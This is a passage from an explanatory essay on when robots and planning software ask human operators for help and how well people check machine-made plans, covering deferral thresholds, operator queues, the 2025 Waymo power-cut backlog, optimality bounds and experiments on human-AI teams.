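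Yuan and colleagues compared this method with two others. In one, a person watched the robot and intervened at will. In the other, the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its control program disagreed. When a real arm had to insert a block into a hole, people intervened in 5% of steps with the new method, 6% when they watched and 26% when disagreement triggered the requests. The 5% figure counts a spoken question as a single step, which favours the new method. The comparison also leaves out the effort of watching, which favours the human monitor.

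Disagreement did badly partly because there are several good ways to grip an object. The same problem would arise in route planning, where two routes can visit 20 sites in very different orders and be almost equally long. A robot that asked a person whenever its planners disagreed would often ask about a choice that hardly matters.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a robot arm predicts how far its next movement will differ from an expert's and asks for help when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues choose the threshold by running complete practice tasks at many settings and counting the failures. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 20% and one setting produces 25 failures in 200 tasks. A robot with a true failure rate of 20% would fail 25 times or fewer less than 1% of the time, so the setting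 probably meets the target. The method applies a stricter test when it compares many settings, then chooses the passing setting with the fewest requests for help.

In simulation, the robot met its target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task type and missed it by about one percentage point in the other. With one of the three models, it succeeded in an average of 62.8% of tasks when it never asked for help, 65.5% when it asked at random moments, and 72.0% when it asked equally often but chose the moments. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing when to ask.

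The "expert" in this experiment was another trained program, which answered immediately. The robot consulted it at 49% of decision points on average, and at 66% in the longest tasks, where it succeeded only 42.7% of the time. A person who had to answer that often would almost be driving the robot. Liu and colleagues' theoretical limit on the failure rate also includes the expert's failure rate, so a guarantee based on a perfect helper would not hold for a tired operator.

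### When the case is hard for both

In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) gave language models 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and sent a question to a human expert when the model's reasoning was unusually long. When Qwen3 deferred 7.5% of the questions, its error rate on the rest fell from about 3% to below 1%. DeepSeek-R1's error rate fell from 5.8% to about 3% when it deferred up to 20%. OpenAI's o3 did not improve, so a signal that works for one model may not work for another.

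Zellinger and Thomson did not involve a human expert, but assumed that one would answer every question instantly and perfectly. They warn of a possible "accuracy drag", in which the questions hardest for the model are also hardest for the person.

Qwen3 originally got 14 questions wrong, an error rate of 2.8%. When it could defer, it deferred about 38 questions and got at most four of the others wrong, so on its own it would have missed at least ten of the deferred questions, or about a quarter. An expert who missed half of the deferred questions would add 19 errors, and the combined system would do worse than the model alone. Nobody could predict this from the expert's average score on ordinary questions.

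Franco and colleagues' experiments support the warning for NP-hard problems, since people also did worse on the kinds of instances that take computers longest. p and q probably rise together on these instances, so deferring to a person would help little. But when a robot lacks a fact that the operator knows, p rises while q stays low. Whether the robot should defer at a given confidence score can therefore depend on why it is uncertain.

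Zellinger and Thomson suggest choosing experts by how well they do on difficult questions alone. A rescue service could likewise test its operators on recorded cases in which the robot's software failed. If the operators did no better than the software, the service should look for another way to handle those cases.

One option is to hand the decision to a different program. In *Stop Going in Circles*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a small, fast model to choose actions in text-based games. When the small model was about to repeat an action for the third time in the same situation, a larger language model took over for two actions. In games about household tasks, the success rate rose from 77.6% with the small model alone to an average of 98.6% across seven choices of larger model.

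A repeated action is easy to detect without estimating confidence, but it signals a problem only after the program is stuck. In a cooking game where some actions could not be undone, the combined system succeeded in 84.1% of games, about ten percentage points below the larger models alone. For a robot that might pull out a beam, the signal has to come before the first attempt.

### Signals from a solver

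A robot can also ask for help because something has visibly gone wrong. Ly, Lu and Havoutis (2024) built *InteLiPlan*, a household robot system that asks for guidance when it cannot find or reach an object, when several objects fit the request, when the request is vague or when an action fails. These signals are useful because they show the person what kind of information the robot needs. A solver produces similar signals when it finds no feasible plan, reaches its time limit or returns a plan with a large optimality gap.

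A robot has the best reason to ask a person when it has proved that no feasible plan exists. More computing cannot help, because the constraints contradict each other. Many solvers can list a small group of conflicting constraints, such as "search all 40 rooms", "return with 20% of the battery" and "finish within three hours". The commander can then decide which one to relax. That decision depends on values, so the commander's answer is useful however hard the original problem was to compute.

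If the solver runs out of time before finding a plan, one may still exist, so the system should first try a heuristic, divide the problem into parts or adapt an earlier plan. It should ask the operator if these attempts fail, or if the operator may know that the deadline can be extended.

A plan's optimality gap limits how much the robot can gain by asking a person for a better one. If a plan costs 600 units and its gap is 5%, no other plan can save more than 30. If asking costs 20, the operator would have to find two-thirds of the largest possible saving to break even. Since people usually plan worse than a good program, the robot should carry out the plan. With a gap of 40%, the possible saving is 240 and more effort may be worthwhile, though a large gap can also come from a weak bound. The robot should usually try computing for longer or using a second solver before asking a person, unless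 the operator can see a pattern on the map that the program has missed.

These signals are calculated only from the problem as written, so they cannot detect a wrong objective or a missing constraint. If the map still shows a collapsed stairwell as open, the solver receives the same input as it would for a sound one, so it performs the same steps and reports the same optimality gap.

*Context-Aware LLM-Based Safe Control Against Latent Risks* (Luu, Ho and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in perception. It defines latent risks as those that depend on variables nobody has observed or specified. For example, children may be hidden behind a school bus, or a system may label everyone a "pedestrian" and ignore that small children move less predictably. The system can therefore miss the danger even when it assigns the label with high confidence.

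Conformal prediction is a partial exception, because people mark the correct answers in the practice scenarios. If users in those scenarios object to metal bowls in microwaves, the calibration accounts for that, but it cannot account for an objection that never came up.

The system needs information from outside the problem to detect a wrong objective. It could compare the robot's predicted battery use with its actual use, or check the map against a new camera image. For the most serious decisions, designers should require a person's approval in advance rather than rely on the machine to report uncertainty.

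### How many questions one person can answer

If 20 robots each ask two questions an hour, the operator receives 40 questions. At 90 seconds per answer, these take the full hour. The operator has no time for anything else, and a backlog from a busy ten minutes never clears.

Queues become long well before this point because questions arrive at uneven intervals. Suppose they arrive at random and take 90 seconds to answer on average. The standard queueing model, which assumes exponentially distributed answer times, gives an average delay of 90 seconds divided by the share of the operator's time that is free. With ten robots, half the operator's time is free, so the average delay is three minutes.

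This delay is part of c in the deferral rule. In the floor example, c could be 5 units for the operator's attention plus 5 for each minute the robot waits, so a three-minute delay gives the original value of 20. In the table, the operator is wrong 3% of the time, and the robot would lose 80 on average by deciding alone.

| Robots | Operator's time in use | Average delay | Expected loss from asking |
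|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 50 |
| 16 | 80% | 7.5 minutes | 72.5 |
| 17 | 85% | 10 minutes | 85 |
| 19 | 95% | 30 minutes | 185 |
| 20 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

With 16 robots, asking is still better than deciding alone. With 17, the whole team does better deciding alone, although neither the software nor the operator has become less accurate. The model assumes that robots keep asking at the same rate while others wait. In practice, a waiting robot may ask nothing new, which limits the queue, but only because the robot is idle. Operators may also make more mistakes when they hurry, which would raise q as well as c. Trials with supervised swarms, described below, measured operators' workload directly.

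A robot could consider the length of the queue when deciding whether to ask a person. As the delay grows, it should ask only about cases with a larger expected benefit, and the system should put the most valuable questions first. A question expected to prevent a loss of 500 should come before ten that would each prevent a loss of 10. Neither a fixed confidence threshold nor KnowNo's cut-off adjusts to the queue.

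More operators would help with a steady flow of questions, but a single event can make every robot ask at once.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights in large parts of San Francisco. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Several Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

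According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo calls these people "fleet response" agents (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). On the Saturday of the San Francisco outage, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The outage caused a sudden rise in requests and a backlog, and in some cases the slow replies added to the congestion.

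The number of crossings does not show how many requests the agents received, but requests at even a small share of crossings would have been a heavy load. If one crossing in 20 had led to a request, the agents would have received 350. At 90 seconds each, these would have taken almost nine hours to answer. If they had all arrived within two hours, at least five agents would have had to do nothing else. These figures are illustrative, and the explanation for the delays is the company's own.

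Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution", a phrase quoted by IoT Insider. On a normal day, the requests probably caused little disruption, because only a few cars met a broken traffic light and an agent was free to answer. During the power cut, the risk at each junction may have been much the same, but the delay was longer and each waiting car could hold up others. A request that made sense for one car could therefore do harm when many cars made it.

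The junctions were not a hard computational problem, since the software already had a rule for crossing them and requested confirmation that the rule was safe to apply. Clearing the resulting jam may have been harder. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so certain cars had to move first. Remote agents who deal with each car separately may not see the right order. Finding that order is a small version of the problem of moving many robots without collisions, and a planning program could probably solve it better than a group of agents.

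As the power cut continued, Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo later announced a software update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. This should reduce the number of requests, because a car with data showing that the whole district has lost power has less need to send a request about each dark traffic light.

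A system could also combine similar requests. If 50 cars ask whether to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, a supervisor could answer once for the whole district and leave the agents to deal with junctions where a car has detected something else, such as a police officer directing traffic. Cars that receive no answer within a set time could park at the kerb if they can reach it safely.

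## Whether a person can check a plan made by a machine

When a robot asks for approval, the operator usually sees a finished plan and has to judge whether it obeys the stated constraints, whether it is the best plan or close to it, and whether the stated problem matches the real one. A computer can usually check the constraints quickly. Checking the plan's quality can be as hard as solving the problem, and checking the problem statement takes information about the situation that the solver does not have.

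People who rely on optimisation models include clinicians who approve surgical schedules and planners who allocate disaster relief (Aydın, Birbil and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable Optimization*). These clinicians and planners may know their patients or the disaster area very well but have never built such a model.

### A drone with a 10 kg limit

Suppose a relief drone can carry 10 kg and three parcels are waiting. The values are points that the relief service has assigned.

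| Parcel | Weight | Value | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 kg | 30 | 5.0 |
| B | 5 kg | 23 | 4.6 |
| C | 5 kg | 22 | 4.4 |

This is a small knapsack problem. A simple heuristic loads the parcels in order of value per kilogram. It loads A first, and then neither B nor C fits, so the drone leaves with parcels worth 30. B and C together weigh exactly 10 kg and are worth 45.

An operator can check that the load is within the weight limit by adding 5 and 5. Adding the weights of 1,000 parcels would be tedious for a person, but a computer would still do it at once. The value of the load is just as easy to add up. Aigner, Goerigk and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Data-driven Explainability in Mathematical Optimization*, note that this makes any two plans easy to compare. If an operator asks why the drone is not carrying A, the short answer is that A alone is worth 30, while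 B and C together are worth 45.

This kind of answer helps only an operator who already has another plan in mind, and Aigner and colleagues consider that unlikely in complex problems. It also shows only that the plan is better than one alternative. With 40 parcels there are about a trillion possible loads, and the operator will think of very few of them.

### Bounds as evidence of quality

A bound compares the plan with all the alternatives at once. As with the tour of Korean bars, a solver can calculate one by allowing fractional answers, such as part of a parcel. The most valuable load would then be all of A and 4 kg of B, worth 30 + 4 × 4.6 = 48.4, and no load of whole parcels can be worth more. B and C together are worth 45, or 93% of the bound, so their value must be within about 7% of the best possible.

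B and C are the best load, so the whole gap comes from the loose bound. The bound is still useful because it shows that the heuristic's load, A alone, might be poor, since it reaches only 62% of the 48.4 bound. Without the bound, an operator would see a drone with 4 kg to spare and no parcel small enough to add, which looks reasonable.

A solver can close the gap by splitting the problem into two cases. If the drone carries A, nothing else fits and the value is 30. If it leaves A behind, it can carry everything else, for a value of 45. These are the only two cases, so 45 is the best possible value.

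A person can follow this proof easily, but each additional parcel can double the number of cases. The solver avoids most of them by calculating an upper bound on the value of each case and dropping any case whose bound is no higher than the value of the best plan so far. This works very well for knapsack problems. In *A New Class of Hard Problem Instances for the 0-1 Knapsack Problem*, Jooken, Leyman and De Causmaecker report that algorithms can quickly solve large instances with thousands of yes/no choices. The researchers had to construct harder test problems because the existing ones had become too easy.

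The solver's proof may still be useless to the operator. Aigner and colleagues point out that only a few kinds of problem let people see directly why a plan is best. If a depot needs the five cheapest batteries out of 50, the operator can check that none of the other 45 costs less than the fifth-lowest price. If a fleet is moving through a building and the robots already fill every doorway on the only way out, no plan can move them faster. For other problems, a proof of optimality is typically as hard to understand as the plan itself.

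The operator therefore has to rely on software for this check. Some solvers reduce the trust required by recording every step of the proof, so that a separate, much simpler program can check it. Plans from language models and simple heuristics usually come with no bound. Demirović's *Transparent AI by Design* names the lack of performance guarantees as one of two key challenges for black-box AI. But a separate program can supply the bound. If a language model proposed loading only A, a few lines of ordinary code could calculate the bound of 48.4 and warn the operator that a much better load might exist.

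### When the stated problem is wrong

Now suppose that parcel C contains medicine that the heat in the drone's hold would spoil, but nobody entered a rule against flying it. The load of B and C still weighs 10 kg and is worth 45, and the proof that no load is worth more is still correct for the problem the solver received. The plan therefore passes both calculations, even though it is wrong to include C.

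Without C, the best load is A alone, because A and B together weigh 11 kg. That load looked poor when C was available. The bound does not reveal this change; it stays at 48.4 because the imaginary load used to calculate it contains only A and B.

*The Price of an Explanation* (2026) indicates how often an answer can pass every stated test and still be wrong. Its system wrote programs for 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark that requires working out a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case. The system found a program that fitted all the examples for 106 puzzles, but it solved at most 68. Many rules fit the examples, and people settle on the intended one because they share assumptions that the examples do not state.

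The designers of these puzzles leave the rule unstated on purpose, so the proportion is weak evidence about robot plans. But the errors in the drone example have the same cause, an unstated rule. A loading clerk would keep medicine out of a hot hold without instructions, whereas a solver would not. The clerk must know what the parcel contains to do this, so a person checking the plan could not catch the error from a screen that lists only "C, 5 kg, 22 points".

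### Plans that people find easier to understand

If a problem has several equally good plans, the system could show the operator the one that is easiest to understand. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) studied which optimal solutions people find easier to understand. The task was to pack seven to nine items into four to six bins of different capacities, filling as much of the bins as possible. A solver produced several optimal packings for each problem. Participants first solved seven problems themselves, then saw pairs of optimal packings side by side and chose the one in each pair they found easier to understand.

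The main analysis covered 73 people and 1,668 choices. Three features of a packing made people less likely to choose it. For each feature, the table shows how much the odds of choosing a packing fell when it measured one standard deviation higher than its rival.

| Feature | When a packing scores as more complex | Fall in the odds of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Visual order | The display does not list bins and items by size | 31% |
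| Similarity to a heuristic | The packing differs from one that fills the largest bin first with the largest items | 27% |
| Contents of each bin | Bins hold many items or are about half full | 21% |

For two packings with equal scores, the chance of choosing the one on the right was about 45%. A difference of one standard deviation lowered this chance by six to nine percentage points, depending on the feature. These effects are modest, and the three features and a control for layout together explained only about 8% of the variation in choices. People also decided about 4% faster for each standard deviation by which two packings differed in their similarity to the heuristic. The other two features had no reliable effect on speed.

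Some of this is easy to apply. Sorting a list of parcels by weight does not change the plan, and a solver can break ties in favour of the simpler plan. Pegler and colleagues also suggest adding small penalties for complexity to the solver's goal, though this could make the plan slightly worse.

The preference for heuristic-like plans could be a problem when the plans are not equally good. The drone's heuristic load, A alone, follows an obvious rule but is worth a third less than B and C together. The experiment could not show whether people would favour such a load, because both packings in every pair were optimal. It also measured only preference, on small problems, among people recruited online who had no special expertise. Pegler and colleagues propose that future studies ask people to check constraints and find errors, which would be closer to an operator's job. They cite earlier work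 suggesting that people may struggle to pick the best solution even when the options differ in quality.

### Explaining an optimiser's choice

Another approach adds an explanation without changing the plan. University of Surrey's *We trust AI with life and death decisions* describes a study by Wolfgang Garn and Mehrdad Amirghasemi, published in *Annals of Operations Research*, that uses the knapsack problem as its example. Their method trains a machine-learning model on the problem and applies standard explanation techniques to that model. This produces a plain-language explanation of which constraints mattered most and what ruled an option out, such as too many heavy items in the load.

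Garn and Amirghasemi conclude that interpretable models can solve knapsack problems effectively. The university suggests using them in delivery drones, which must balance battery life, weight and safety requirements. Its account includes no accuracy figures and no test of whether people who read the explanations caught more bad plans. Such an explanation also describes what the learned model does, which in an unusual case may differ from how the optimiser reaches its answer.

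Explanations can also contradict themselves. One learned model might predict that the drone takes B and C, while another predicts that the load is worth 40. *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization* (2025) addresses this by jointly fitting the explanations of the value and the individual choices. The paper compared this method with two that fit each part separately, on 40 knapsack problems with 25 items each. The solver could take fractions of items, which makes these problems easy because loading by value per kilogram always gives the best answer. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the method explains the whole-parcel choices that make the drone's problem hard.

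Aigner and colleagues make plans easier to explain by having the solver look for a plan that is both good and similar to plans that people accepted in similar situations. A manager can then justify today's route by pointing to last month's. On artificial and real road networks, this lengthened the routes only slightly. However, it can make the computation much harder. They prove that finding such a plan can be NP-hard even if the only aim is to match a single number from one past plan. An example is choosing parcels whose total weight exactly equals that of an earlier load. For shortest routes, the problem stays easy if similarity means using the same important roads or bridges.

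Similarity to past plans is weak evidence that a plan is right, though it is reassuring. If the drone carried medicine last month and nobody noticed that the medicine had spoiled, a new plan with the same mistake would resemble one that had seemed to work.

### When an explanation helps people catch errors

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking an AI's answer as a choice in which people weigh the effort against the benefits. In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How often they accepted wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was and how much money they could earn. Many earlier experiments had found that explanations did not reduce over-reliance. The paper suggests that some of those explanations did too little to make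 the answer easier to check.

In a maze, for example, if the AI only names an exit, the participant has to solve the maze to check it, but if the AI also marks a path, the participant only has to follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. A written assurance that the AI has compared all the exits would not save the participant any work.

Suppose an operator expects 5% of plans to contain an error, and catching one is worth 200 points. If checking always finds the error, it is worth an average of 10 points per plan. Checking by solving the problem again takes time and effort worth 30 points, so the operator does better to approve the plan unchecked. An explanation that reduces the effort of checking to 4 points makes it worthwhile. One that reduces it to 15 points makes checking easier than solving the problem again, but still not worthwhile.

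On these figures, improving the planner gives people less reason to check its plans. If only 1% of plans contain an error, a check is worth 2 points on average, and even the good explanation is no longer worth reading. This may be one source of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. A rescue service can respond by making the check easier still, or by requiring it only where an error would lose far more than 200 points.

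A persuasive explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. It proposes judging explanations by how well they help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and finds that making them better at this requires outside information suited to the subject. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), explanations from a language model made people more efficient but also led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

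*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared explanations with direct evidence. People checked answers that an AI had produced from a document. Some had only the document, some also had passages that a search program had retrieved from it, and some had an explanation written by a language model. Both aids saved time, but the explanations also made people rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. The retrieved passages were a good compromise for simple checks, though the full document may have been better for complex ones.

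A written explanation of the drone's plan might correctly state that parcels B and C make the best use of the 10 kg limit. This could make the operator more confident in a load that ruins the medicine. A photograph of the label on parcel C would expose the error and takes a second to read.

Even direct evidence is of little use if too much arrives at once. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed 26 students recordings of simulated search missions in which several drones changed their behaviour and explained why. The students knew how such drones operate, but 83% could not understand or validate all the simultaneous events. Some of the reports were false. In one recording, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it.

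After this exercise, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang put the video frames behind each decision next to its explanation, so an operator could see the ball without searching the screen. They also limited detailed explanations to decisions in which the drone had low confidence. This gives operators less to read, but if the drone misidentified the ball as a person with high confidence, the operator would get no detailed explanation and would have to notice the error in the ordinary video.

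### Dividing the checks between software and people

Software should check the constraints and calculate the bound for every plan, because it does both faster and more reliably than a person. The operator should use the time this saves to check the goals and assumptions: whether the point values reflect what the relief service wants, whether each parcel contains what is listed, and whether a rule is missing.

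In Tang and colleagues' factory system, the software checks every proposal before it takes effect. If no proposal passes, the system makes no new assignment in that round. If it cannot find an acceptable repair after a disturbance, it marks the affected work as blocked or postpones it.

The guarantee given by Tang and colleagues depends on assumptions that still have to be checked. They assume that each recorded battery level is no higher than the real one, that the labels for what each robot can do are correct, that the list of reserved workstations is complete, and that the record does not omit or understate any temporary restriction. Sensors can test the battery levels, but someone who knows what is happening in the building has to judge whether the list of restrictions is complete.

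Software can reduce this part of the work by finding the assumptions that matter most. For the drone, the solver could remove each parcel in turn and solve the problem again. Without A, the best load is still B and C. Without B or without C, the value drops from 45 to 30. The operator would then need to confirm only that B and C may fly. This takes three extra runs of the solver, and the operator reads two labels instead of three. If the drone were carrying 20 of 1,000 parcels, the operator would read 20 labels instead of 1,000, because removing a parcel that isn't in the load cannot make the plan worse.

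This method tests only the assumptions in the model. It would not reveal that a new power cable crosses the flight path, or that a clinic needs the bandages in parcel A today but does not need parcel B until next week. To find such gaps, the operator needs access to people at the clinic and the landing site, and enough time to ask them.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* warns that splitting a review into smaller checks makes each check easier but adds new ways to go wrong. A pharmacist might confirm that parcel C contains the right medicine, and a flight operator might confirm that the drone can lift it, while each assumes the other has checked whether it may fly. The relief service should therefore make one named person responsible for that check before the solver runs.

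## What experiments show about people correcting AI advice

An operator who reviews a robot's decisions improves them only by correcting more errors than he or she adds. Suppose the machine is wrong in a share e of cases. The person corrects a share h of those errors but also changes a share s of the machine's right answers to wrong ones. The two together beat the machine alone when

e × h > (1 − e) × s.

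If the machine is wrong 30% of the time and the person corrects half of its errors, the person can wrongly change up to 21% of its right answers before doing more harm than good. If the machine is wrong only 2% of the time and the person still corrects half of its errors, the limit drops to about 1%. The same operator could therefore improve a weak planner's results but worsen a strong planner's.

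### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It kept 74 of 5,126 papers, those that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several kinds of advice or measured performance in several ways.

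Some experiments measured accuracy and others error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average), with a slight correction for small samples. If the standard deviation is 10 points and a human and AI together score 2.3 points below the better of the two working alone, g is about −0.23.

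On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). By the usual convention, this is a small effect.

However, the human-AI combinations did much better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), which Vaccaro and colleagues call human augmentation. A company that compares assisted operators only with unassisted ones could therefore truthfully report a large gain even if the system would do better without an operator.

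| Results included | g against the better partner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People alone better than AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI alone better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, and in a creation task they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Approving or rejecting a robot's plan is a decision task. Sketching a route for a program to improve, as the volunteers did for the underwater missions, is closer to a creation task.

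### Why the stronger partner matters

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows of the table with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When classifying images of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

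In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 images. In the review task, they changed more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right, for a net loss of four correct answers per 100 reviews. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its error rate does not explain the difference.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, because their meta-analysis did not measure how people decided whom to trust. That judgment matters because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis. Using the higher-scoring partner as the baseline also lowers g slightly, because that partner may have been lucky. This matters mainly when the partners are almost equal, so it probably explains little of the −0.54.

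Programs often do better than people on NP-hard planning problems, as the program did in most of the underwater missions. The meta-analysis therefore suggests that performance would drop if people like those volunteers had the final say over each route. But an operator who has heard that a stairwell collapsed can judge better than the program whether the robot can use it. Designers should compare people and software separately for each kind of decision, because an average over the whole mission hides these differences.

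### What the average leaves out

Results varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the variation in effect sizes reflects real differences rather than sampling error. The average effect is therefore a poor predictor for any particular system. It is even less reliable for robots because the experiments mostly resembled office work, such as classifying images, predicting house prices or writing code. The review also excluded tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone.

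Many experiments counted all errors equally, which is a more serious limitation for critical decisions. Suppose a robot's software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. Eighteen errors cause delays that lose 10 points each, and two destroy a robot and lose 1,000 points each, for a total loss of 2,180 points. One operator prevents both disasters but adds 30 delays, which lowers accuracy from 98% to 95.2% but cuts the loss to 480 points. Another prevents 15 delays but misses both disasters, which raises accuracy to 99.5% but leaves a loss of 2,030 points.

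In a preprint of the meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person may be worth including for this reason even when the AI is more accurate on average, but only if the person actually reduces the number of rare, very serious errors. The average g cannot show whether that happens.

Publication bias is less of a worry for the main result. Journals would presumably prefer to publish successful combinations, which would raise the average, but the average was still negative. The preprint found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, so the gain of 0.64 may be too high.

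### Newer systems

Studies from the end of the period gave some reason to expect improvement. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. It also cites a 2021 test of three difficult tasks in which people and an AI together did no better than the AI alone, even though the examples were unlike the AI's training data. Rescue robots often face unfamiliar conditions, and designers should not assume that an operator will compensate for the software's weaknesses there.

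The same three researchers have since reviewed experiments with generative AI, such as language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which appeared in the earlier review. People with AI assistance again did better than people without it, with a g of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). They again did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Excluding outlying experiments changed this second g to −0.20, which was still statistically significant.

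The loss of −0.35 is based on only the 54 of 451 experiments in *AutoAnalysis* that provided a result for the AI alone. The other experiments show whether AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone.

The method needs more checking too. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and copied out the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from another company checked others. That AI agreed with 90% of the decisions made from abstracts and 83% of those made from full texts. The researchers call for larger, independent audits. Still, two reviews that used different methods and largely separate experiments found results in the same direction.

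### Following wrong advice

People show automation bias when they follow a machine's wrong advice or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Two experiments from 2026 measured the first form.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The participants first worked alone. Two weeks later they saw the same images with an AI's estimates, which were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for many of the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

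With the AI, the average error fell from about 14.4 to 12.0 percentage points. Some of this gain could come from practice, since everyone did the assisted round second. The comparison is also with unassisted experts, so it shows augmentation (experts do better with the AI than without it) but not synergy (experts and the AI together do better than either alone).

Rosbach and colleagues then checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right switched to the wrong side, in line with incorrect advice. In 29, an expert corrected an error in line with correct advice.

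Advice can therefore reduce average error while turning right decisions into wrong ones. For example, the true figure might be 28%, when the expert's estimate is 40% and the AI's is 8%. If the expert settles on the midpoint of 24%, the error falls from 12 points to four, but the new estimate is on the wrong side of the limit. A robot that may cross a floor only if the floor can carry 100 kg could go wrong in the same way.

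The 7% figure may be too high or too low. No group repeated the task without AI, so some experts might have changed their minds anyway. But many of the 560 assessments left no room for this error, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate would be higher if it counted only cases where an expert who was initially right received wrong advice.

The countdown did not make these reversals more common, with 19 in each condition. But when they happened under time pressure, the final estimates were off by 27.8 points on average, compared with 19.4 without it. Experts also gave the AI's figure more weight when they had to hurry. The difference in error is tentative because there were so few cases, but it is a warning for operators who must answer within seconds.

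Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, studied how people check a program that looks for cyberattacks on drones. The program used data from a drone and its radio traffic to give a verdict on each of 20 alerts, and 57 people with some background in AI judged whether the verdicts were right. One group saw only the verdicts, another also had a dashboard of charts explaining them, and a third could question a language model that drew on the same explanations. Everyone recorded a decision before and after using the system.

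| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Wrong first decisions corrected after right advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right first decisions kept despite wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Nguyen and colleagues chose the 20 alerts so that the program was right on 14, which means anyone who accepted every verdict would have scored 70%. People who saw only the verdict scored lower than that, and those who used the chat scored about the same. The dashboard group scored four points higher, but with only 19 people per group this lead could be chance. Much of the benefit of the explanations may have come from making people agree more often with a program that was usually right.

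The last row of the table matters most for a safeguard. When the program was wrong and the person had been right, people who used the chat kept their own answer only 11% of the time. They also rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard, so an operator's satisfaction with an interface is little evidence that it helps them catch errors.

Nguyen and colleagues made this a severe test by deliberately including wrong verdicts that the program gave with high confidence. The program's confidence might help people more in ordinary use.

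### Rare errors and fading skills

Both experiments gave people many errors to find, but a good robot planner may produce a serious one only once in several hundred plans. People who approve hundreds of sound plans in a row may stop looking closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who must repeatedly give permission before the agent can continue. They also cite evidence that experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct if it passes its automated tests.

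Short experiments can't measure this loss of vigilance well. In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, participants typically judged 30 cases. If the machine made one error in every 200 cases, about 86% of participants would never see one. Each participant would have to judge 2,000 cases to see ten errors on average. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore overestimate how well an operator would notice a rare one.

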